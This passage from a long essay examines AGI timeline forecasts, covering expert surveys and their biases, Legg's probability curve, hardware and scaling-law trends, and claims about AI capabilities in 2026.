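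The middle half of the dates for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080. One respondent chose 3050, and two implied that human-level AI would never happen. Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents somewhat more pessimistic than those at AGI-09, especially about the 90% date. Some of the difference is due to the definition, which requires scientific creativity as well as skill at conversation. The 50% date is ten years later than AGI-09's date for the Turing test but only five years later than its date for Nobel-quality science.

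They also asked how likely it was that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One quiz is not enough to judge how well people forecast, but even a well-informed audience was only mildly confident about a contest a month away.

In December 2012 Müller and Bostrom hosted AGI-12, the group's annual conference, also in Oxford, and emailed the participants a questionnaire about ten days later. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "human level" because they thought those terms might put some people off. Of the 111 people who had attended AGI-12 or a companion meeting on its risks, 72 replied. Their median dates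 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing were 2022, 2040 and 2065.

| Poll | What the machine has to do | Replies | 10% chance by | Median guess, or 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | Not asked | After 2056 | Not asked |
| Klein, 2007 | Surpass human-level intelligence | 888 | Not asked | 2030–2050 | Not asked |
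| AGI-09 | Pass a Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI-12 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |

Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to three other groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and let people choose as many as they liked. Of the 170 people who replied across the four groups, 48% chose cognitive science, 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures, 40% neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. A third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

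Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, although in theory people's views about what was missing should have affected their dates. Perhaps ticking boxes is too crude a way to record such views. Many respondents may also have based their dates on a general feeling about when AGI would arrive rather than on any particular theory.

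### Who answers a survey about AGI?

All these polls are open to selection bias, meaning some opinions are more likely than others to end up in the sample. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be too optimistic. People who think AGI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers have the most relevant expertise, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. The same reasoning applies more weakly to AI researchers in general, compared with people outside the field.

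Comparing the groups in the 2012–2013 poll gives some idea of how large the bias might be:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-12 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

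The AGI group's dates were only ten years earlier than those of the most cited authors at the 50% level and five years earlier at the 90% level, which at face value is a surprisingly small difference between enthusiasts and the mainstream. But 71 of the 100 most cited authors did not reply. Roughly half of the 29 who did gave a 50% date before 2050. Depending on how the other 71 would have answered, between about 15 and 85 of the 100 expected an even chance of human-level AI before 2050, a range that allows almost any conclusion about what leading AI researchers thought.

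The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and thought that discussing imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many of the people who did not reply felt the same way, the published dates are much earlier than experts as a whole would give. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The two from the most cited group gave earlier dates than was typical for that group, and the one philosopher's answer fell between the median and the mean for the philosophers' group. As Müller and Bostrom say, these answers do not support the worry, but they come from people who gave in on the third or fourth request, and the other 25 may well have agreed with Dreyfus.

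Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their medians. Only 4% of respondents said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, but 16.5% said that it would never reach 90%. Counting the "never" answers as later than every date given would make the overall median date for a 90% chance later than 2075.

The Dartmouth poll probably suffered less from this problem, because voting took a few seconds and the sceptics were already in the room. But its question was the hardest to answer optimistically, so nobody can tell how much of the pessimism came from the audience and how much from the wording. Later surveys suggest that wording can have a large effect. When researchers in 2016 asked machine-learning experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median dates were 2056 or later. When they asked about specific occupations and then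 about all occupations, the dates were 2106 or later, although the two questions describe nearly the same situation.

### How good are experts at this?

Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI have often been inaccurate. They cited work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and noted that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years in the future, whenever people make them. Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that few people will hold them to it. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, AGI researchers also get no feedback for decades.

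The polls fit this pattern only loosely. The 50% date was 31 years away at AGI-09, 39 years away in the 2011 Oxford survey and 28 years away at AGI-12. It was 2040 at both AGI conferences, so it had not receded between 2009 and 2012, though the definitions were different and three years is a short test.

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with intelligence "at adult human level". One chose ten years, 17 chose 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom report these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people. The median answer was 50 years, which would be 2022. AI Impacts points out that this contradicts the common belief that early AI researchers were all wildly optimistic. The famous failed predictions came from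 a few prominent people, who were not necessarily typical of the field.

Experts' predicted dates can also shift by more years than have passed between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, included some people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years after only three years. In two later surveys that AI Impacts lists, the 50% date moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Such large changes make it hard to treat any single survey as a measurement of something experts know.

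Starting around 2012, Hanson instead asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. For subfields that had not already passed that level, all but one of the answers were below 10% of the distance. At 10% every 20 years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years. This method is attractive because experts know more about their field's past than its future. But it assumes that progress continues at the same rate. Only one of the six people who commented on the rate thought it was speeding up. The method also requires experts to know how much progress human-level ability takes in total, which may be as hard as predicting the date. Similar questions in the 2016 survey did not seem to produce such distant dates, although nobody had analysed the answers carefully.

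### Kurzweil and Goertzel

In the best-known individual forecast, Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. His date was 11 years earlier than the median estimate for that test among respondents at AGI-09, but within the range they considered possible.

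Kurzweil relied heavily on hardware trends but expected the software to take longer. In one of his timelines, as much computing power as a brain uses would cost $1,000 by 2020, and human-level AI would follow in 2029. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s and allowed no extra time for the software.

Goertzel's forecasts were less definite. In a 2006 talk to transhumanists, he suggested that a singularity could be ten years away if people really tried. This forecast is almost impossible to refute, because if it fails, its defenders can say that people did not try hard enough. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of most respondents at AGI-09 that a massive effort would save only a few years.

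The following year, Goertzel (2007) was more careful and gave no date for AGI itself. He predicted a revival of research on general intelligence within 5 to 15 years, between 2012 and 2022. He thought a single announcement of a moderate breakthrough would make the field grow very quickly. He also disliked human-level intelligence as a goal, because he thought it was too low and meant little for a mind radically unlike a person's.

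### Legg's distribution

Legg gave the most precise forecast of the group. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and had added that sceptics would deny it when it happened. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he replaced the single date with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, and the mean was 2028. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

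Legg said he had not become more pessimistic. His mean estimate was later than his mode because he now counted the probability he gave to the 2030s, which pulled the average later. His confidence came largely from what he had learned that year about the brain's algorithms.

Carl Shulman objected that the range was too narrow. He asked whether most people with similar intelligence and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give dates so close together. If not, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him before he could be 90% sure.

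Legg was unusually confident compared with the respondents to the Oxford survey a little over a year later. Everyone who gave dates in that survey put the 50% chance at 2030 or later and the 90% chance at 2050 or later, while Legg had put at least 90% on AGI by 2036. If Legg thought the chance by 2036 was 95%, an equally well-informed colleague thought it was 45%, and Legg had no reason to trust his own judgement more, he should have ended up at about 70%.

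Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in designing an AGI and also thought about the exponential growth of computing power. The few he knew who did all three had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this sample was probably biased. Shulman had cited the MIT expert Tenenbaum against him, and Legg wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right." Legg dismissed cognitive science but conceded that he had not had much exposure to it.

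This explains the disagreement, since people who lack important evidence will reach different conclusions, but it doesn't justify such a narrow range. Legg's evidence was that the brain contained a sensible design and that researchers understood parts of it. That is a reason to think AGI is feasible, but it is much less useful for estimating whether the remaining parts would take 10 years or 40.

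On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait can't be negative and long delays are more likely than under an ordinary bell curve.

Legg did not give a median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, but the other two figures determine it. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, then

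$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

and therefore

$$\text{median} = \text{mode}^{1/3} \times \text{mean}^{2/3}$$

Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16. The median is then 13^(1/3) × 16^(2/3), or about 14.9 years, which gives a date of about 2027. The same curve gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 90% range of roughly 2020 to 2039, a little later than the range Legg had stated in 2009.

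Legg was much less certain in an interview with Alexander Kruel, who questioned 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. He gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed. The middle date is almost the same as the median of his curve, but the last is 14 years later than the curve allows. The wider range is easier to defend against Shulman's objection. His forecast was still optimistic compared with those of Kruel's experts, whose median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

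In the same post at the end of 2011, Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. This was a riskier prediction than his date for AGI, because people could check it by the end of 2019.

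## What drove the progress after 2012?

Forecasts of computing power are easier to check than dates for AGI, because manufacturers publish how fast their machines run. The result of the check still depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Climate scientists usually want 64 bits, while neural networks run well on 16 or fewer. A chip can do far more of these low-precision calculations each second than 64-bit ones.

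### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOPS by 2020. The Top500, the standard ranking, ranks machines by a test that uses 64-bit numbers. On that test, Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine of 2020, reached 4.4 × 10^17, and in May 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first in the ranking to pass 10^18. On a test that allows lower precision, Fugaku had passed 10^18 in June 2020. Legg was therefore right by the lower-precision test and about two years too optimistic by the standard one, which is very good for a prediction of a more than 500-fold increase over the fastest machine of 2009.

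Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations a second by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. It reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers and a little over half that speed with 32-bit numbers.

| Forecast | Machine to compare | Speed at higher precision | Speed at lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: 10^18 by 2020 | Fugaku, 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 (64-bit) | 2.0 × 10^18 (mixed) |
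| Moravec: 10^14 for $1,000 by about 2030 | RTX 5080, $999, 2025 | 5.6 × 10^13 (32-bit) | 1.1 × 10^14 (16-bit) |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 for $1,000 in 2020 | RTX 3080, $699, 2020 | 3.0 × 10^13 (32-bit) | 6.0 × 10^13 (16-bit) |

Kurzweil was wrong by a factor of more than 100 at either precision.

Moravec's success needs some qualification. A graphics card is only part of a computer, its published speed is a peak that programs seldom reach, and at 64-bit precision the RTX 5080 runs at less than a hundredth of the speed he wanted. But $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now, which is the list price of a larger Nvidia card that can perform 10^14 operations per second at 32-bit precision. The biggest shortfall is in memory, since Moravec thought a brain held 100 million megabytes and the RTX 5080 has 16,000.

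Moravec was still about right on the price of computing speed. But no existing software can run a human-level mind on that card, and his estimate left out training. A brain that ran at 10^14 operations a second for 30 years would perform about 10^23 operations. OpenAI used roughly three times as many to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 fell far short of a 30-year-old's abilities. Either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought or it learns much more efficiently than GPT-3 did, perhaps because evolution supplied so much of the design. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which a machine running at 10^14 operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to perform.

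### The turn of 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, whose earlier networks Porter had cited in 2008, entered an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. Their neural network, AlexNet, left the right answer out of its top five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images in about a week, using two graphics cards made for games.

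Most of the method behind this progress was decades old. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, to 1963, and notes that others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. After the network produces an output, backpropagation works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed and which way to adjust it. Convolutional networks, which check for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, date from 1982, and researchers were training them by backpropagation in 1989.

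Ordinary processors were too slow to train deep neural networks, because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units needs a million multiplications for every example. These can all be done at the same time, but an ordinary processor does only a few at once and spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. A graphics processor does thousands at once, since it has to colour all the pixels on a screen. According to Hooker, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

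Researchers also needed a large number of images. A network with millions of adjustable connections can simply memorise a small collection of photographs, and the contest's collection, ImageNet, had existed only since 2009. The algorithm was therefore more than 20 years old before researchers had the hardware and data it needed for recognising objects. Krizhevsky's team added useful refinements, but the advance was much closer to Schmidhuber's account of progress than to McCarthy's expectation that AI needed several Einsteins.

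Because of this success, laboratories spent far more on computing. The computing used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, according to figures from Amodei and Hernandez cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). That is more than a tenfold increase every year, whereas growth at the pace of Moore's law would have been eightfold over the six years.

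### What transformers and scaling laws added

Networks for language were harder to speed up. The best around 2015 were recurrent networks such as Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), which Schmidhuber had favoured. A recurrent network reads a text in order, so it can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the 999 before it. The transformer of 2017 removed this restriction. At each position in the text, it uses information directly from the earlier positions, weighted by relevance. During training the computer can process all positions together, which suits graphics processors very well.

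The transformer also needs less computing in total than the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers of various sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of the largest models of 2017.

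In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve with scale in a very regular way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the pattern held over six orders of magnitude. A simplified version of such a scaling law is

$$L = L_{\min} + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and *C* is the computing used in training. *L*min is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent *b* of 0.093 for their transformer. At that value, ten times the computing removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the computing. A DeepMind team using different data found an exponent of 0.154 in 2022, at which halving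 the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the computing.

That is slow progress for the money, but it is predictable, so a company could justify a very expensive training run in advance. It also gives forecasters part of what Yudkowsky said they lacked, a function relating performance to computing. They still don't know at what loss a model becomes generally intelligent, or whether there is such a loss.

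The DeepMind study, known by its model's name, Chinchilla, also corrected Kaplan's advice on how to use additional computing power. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. The Chinchilla team found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, so with 100 times the computing power, both should be ten times larger. This was an algorithmic improvement, although it didn't involve a new kind of network.

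### The bitter lesson or the hardware lottery?

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing had been the most effective by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers kept building their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook these programs as computers got faster.

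Hooker draws a different conclusion from much the same history. She says that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware and software held neural networks back for decades. Most of the specialized machines that companies and governments built for AI in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, suited logical reasoning, as did the programming languages that AI students learned. Then the video games industry paid for chips that happened to be what neural networks needed.

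Sutton and Hooker agree that computing decided which ideas won, but they disagree about whether those ideas won on merit. Hooker admits that this is hard to settle, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Gundlach and colleagues provide a partial test by comparing the transformer with the LSTM. They counted operations rather than hours, so the transformer's speed on graphics processors did not affect the result. The transformer still did better, which favours Sutton. But they also warn that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up an LSTM, whereas researchers have spent years tuning transformers. Ideas that fit the hardware attract that kind of attention, so hardware may have influenced even this comparison.

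In 2020 Hooker also worried that larger networks were bringing smaller returns, and she compared the race to build them to building a ladder to the moon. That worry was at least premature, because laboratories have since increased the computing used in their largest training runs about 10,000-fold and the models have kept improving.

Hooker's argument still matters for judging the designs of the 2000s. Porter had calculated that a system like Goertzel's would spend its time making scattered updates across its memory, which is nearly the opposite of what a graphics processor does well. Hooker describes a later case, capsule networks, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips everyone was using for AI. The success of deep learning is therefore weaker evidence against Goertzel's or Wang's designs than it seems, since nobody has tried them on hardware built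 for them. The lack of such tests isn't evidence for the designs either, and the argument doesn't apply to Cyc, which relied more on people than on computing.

### How much was computing and how much was algorithms?

Researchers often combine the two contributions in one quantity, effective computing, which is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses five times as much computing as last year, and a method that needs a third as much for the same result, its effective computing has grown 15-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, was an early use of the idea. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, and judged this similar in size to the effect of Moore's law.

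Because the contributions multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms. If physical computing grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *e*, then

$$\text{share due to computing} = \frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln e}$$

The research group Epoch AI puts *g* at about 5 in *Trends in AI* (2026), based on the growth since 2020 in the computing used to train the leading language models. Estimates of *e* vary far more. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others put it at 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put it at 6, with a range of 1 to 50. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay giving his own opinion, Ho guesses 10 once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

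| Growth in efficiency each year | Growth in effective computing | Share due to computing | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 59% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% | 71% |

So computing accounts for anywhere from less than a third of the progress to most of it. It would account for all of the progress if efficiency didn't improve at all, which is the bottom of the 2025 range.

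The estimate of 6 shows why the range is so wide. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training computing}) + b$$

The slope *k* measures how much a given recipe gains from more computing, and *b* measures how good the recipe is. Estimating *k* required models that differed in size but not in recipe, and only three suitable families were available, each with four models, all from Meta. The average slope was 0.168. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on those few models, since using the slope from one family alone gives a factor of about 4, and using another gives about 20.

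Efficiency gains measured on tasks machines can already do may also overstate progress towards AGI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that better methods may make these tasks more efficient faster than they enable new ones.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the growth in computing has come mostly from higher spending, rather than from the better chips Moravec had in mind. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, which is about the pace he expected. But the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and on the same logarithmic measure, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in computing. Cheaper chips therefore account for only about 7% to 14% of the growth in effective computing, depending on the row of the table.

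The most important correction to the 1990s view that hardware limited AI is that companies will spend far more on computing than Moravec assumed. He based his date on a computer cheap enough to replace one person, but a company today can train a model once and sell its services to millions of people.

### Do the efficiency gains themselves depend on computing?

The logarithmic split assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this after the 2024 estimate implied, oddly, that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the known improvements from a small transformer one at a time, they found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the switch from LSTMs, predicted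 a 21.7-fold improvement, but the full set produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Their explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as models grow. They extrapolated their curves to the scale of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone with only 10^16 operations, the decade's algorithmic progress may have given just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give.

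If they are right, part of the measured growth in efficiency is really growth in computing. Suppose that a method saves a factor of 10 at one scale and a factor of 100 at a scale 10,000 times larger. A laboratory that moves from the smaller scale to the larger one will record a tenfold rise in efficiency without any new ideas. The gain depends on both the method and the added computing, and no formula can divide the credit between them. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that measured growth depends on the choice of baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models can show efficiency growing 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but no growth when measured against an ordinary transformer.

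The evidence for this is still thin. Their largest transformer had 29 million connections, and they extrapolated from it over several orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation "heroic" in his essay. In their own paper, Ho and colleagues had assumed that efficiency does not depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test whether it does.

The small experiments are still relevant to the argument between Legg and Moravec. Ho reads the curves as showing that the transformer was already 26 times as efficient as the LSTM at 3 × 10^16 operations. The desktop computer that Legg described in 2009 could do 10^13 operations a second at its peak, so it could have finished a run of that size in under an hour, or perhaps a day at realistic speeds. A 1998 personal computer at 500 MIPS would have needed about two years. By 2009, a researcher who had thought of the transformer could therefore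 have shown on a desktop that it was better than the LSTM. This supports Legg's view that by then the missing piece was the algorithm, although making the model useful still took far more computing than he had.

### Where the knowledge came from

Lenat was right that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but people did not have to write it out as rules. OpenWebText, a collection of web pages like the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If only one useful fact could be learned from every 100 tokens, it would hold 90 million facts. Cyc's staff would have needed about 9,000 person-years to enter that many at their old pace. The web already had plenty of such text in 2006, but researchers lacked a method that could learn from it and enough computing power to run that method.

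The quality of the text matters too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of typical training recipes and typical public text collections, using one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computing needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Much of the improvement in the text came from filtering, for example with a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn.

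On this evidence, a good part of what people call algorithmic progress is better knowledge. But Patel and Han's models were tiny, and they suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. The two gains also overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to about 44-fold, but the best recipe and text combined improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

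Companies have also gone back to paying people for knowledge. Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error. This is a little like Lenat's plan, except that the experts supply examples and exercises instead of rules. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

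Models still learn far less efficiently than people. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words, and even the OpenWebText dataset is more than 40 times as long. The view that algorithms limit progress therefore remains quite plausible. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research from 2026.

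### What the machines can do now

By late 2026 the best systems could do things that most people at Dartmouth in 2006 would have thought were many decades away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in a test of ordinary computer use, taking about 40 minutes on each.

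On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of successful independent checks by 27 November. Mathematicians have yet to work through it, and the Clay Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not recognised it. Even if the proof is correct, it was a collaboration, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

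Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any company's model to the games, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Judging whether "the model" is general therefore requires deciding how much of the surrounding software to count as part of it.

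Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, objects that machines are still poor at things people find easy. He wrote in a post, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of training data. Critics replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. They have a point about the 20 hours, but LeCun also complains about robots, and that is harder to answer because none comes close to the physical skill of an eight-year-old.

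Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a narrower definition that leaves out the physical world and requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a small keyboard with no public instructions, and it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games for them. When told to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI because its abilities are uneven, and it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

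Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on work its own staff do. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead its index of test scores. High scores on set problems evidently don't guarantee that a model can do a whole job.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, notes that experts with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The older definitions don't settle the disagreement either. Current systems fail Gubrud's test of doing almost any industrial or military job, if only because of the physical work. Whether they pass Wang's test of learning from experience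 depends on whether a model is learning when it picks up a new game from its notes but its underlying network stays the same.

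## How have the participants' views changed?

Legg has had many chances to revise his date for AGI since 2009 but has hardly changed it. A forecaster can keep his date while changing what he means by AGI or how he expects people to build it, so it is worth checking all three for everyone in the group. Legg, Wang and Yudkowsky have set out their views since the start of 2025. For Goertzel, Hanson, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Hutter, Hawkins and Voss, the comparison rests mainly on books, papers and interviews from 2021 to 2024, so it does not cover their views on the models of 2026.

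### Legg's 2028

In December 2025, the presenter Hannah Fry asked Legg on Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) whether he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He said yes and referred her to his 2009 blog. He was talking about "minimal AGI", a machine that can do any mental task a typical person can. He expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would match everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.

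The 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gives only a most likely year and a mean for "roughly human level AGI", not a year with even odds. The difference is small, since the mean was 2028 and his 2011 forecast implies a median of about 2027.

Keeping the date for so long took more optimism than it seems. The curve Legg described in 2011 put a 43% chance on AGI arriving by the end of 2025. By his own account it had not arrived, so only the rest of the curve still counted:

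$$P(\text{by end of 2028, given not by end of 2025}) = \frac{0.637 - 0.431}{1 - 0.431} \approx 0.36$$

If Legg had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not yet arrived, he should have put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 36%, with a new median of 2030. The figure drops to 25% if "by 2028" means before 2028 begins. Legg said 50%, so he had evidently become more optimistic about the remaining years, though a round number given in an interview may be imprecise.

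Legg has since raised the probability itself. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had raised it to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. His old curve would have left a chance of about 28% by then. The magazine links the increase to a run of results in mathematics and physics but quotes no explanation from Legg.

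His fellow co-founder at DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, has changed his forecast much more. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 his estimate was 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Legg's 2009 post seems to use "roughly human level" to mean the level of an ordinary person rather than a genius, given the word "roughly" and his prediction that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived. The post never defines the phrase, though, so he may have kept his date by lowering his standard. In one respect his standard has risen. He told Kruel that "human level" was a vague term, and that a machine would no doubt be better than people at some things and worse at others, whereas minimal AGI must be at least as good as a typical person at every mental task.

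Legg's proposed test shows how strict this is. He would first give the machine thousands of tasks for which he knows how well people typically do, and failing any one of them would mean failing the whole test. If the machine passed them all, a team of people would spend a month or two looking for a mental task that people can typically do and it can't. They could examine its inner workings, and the machine would fail if they found even one such task.

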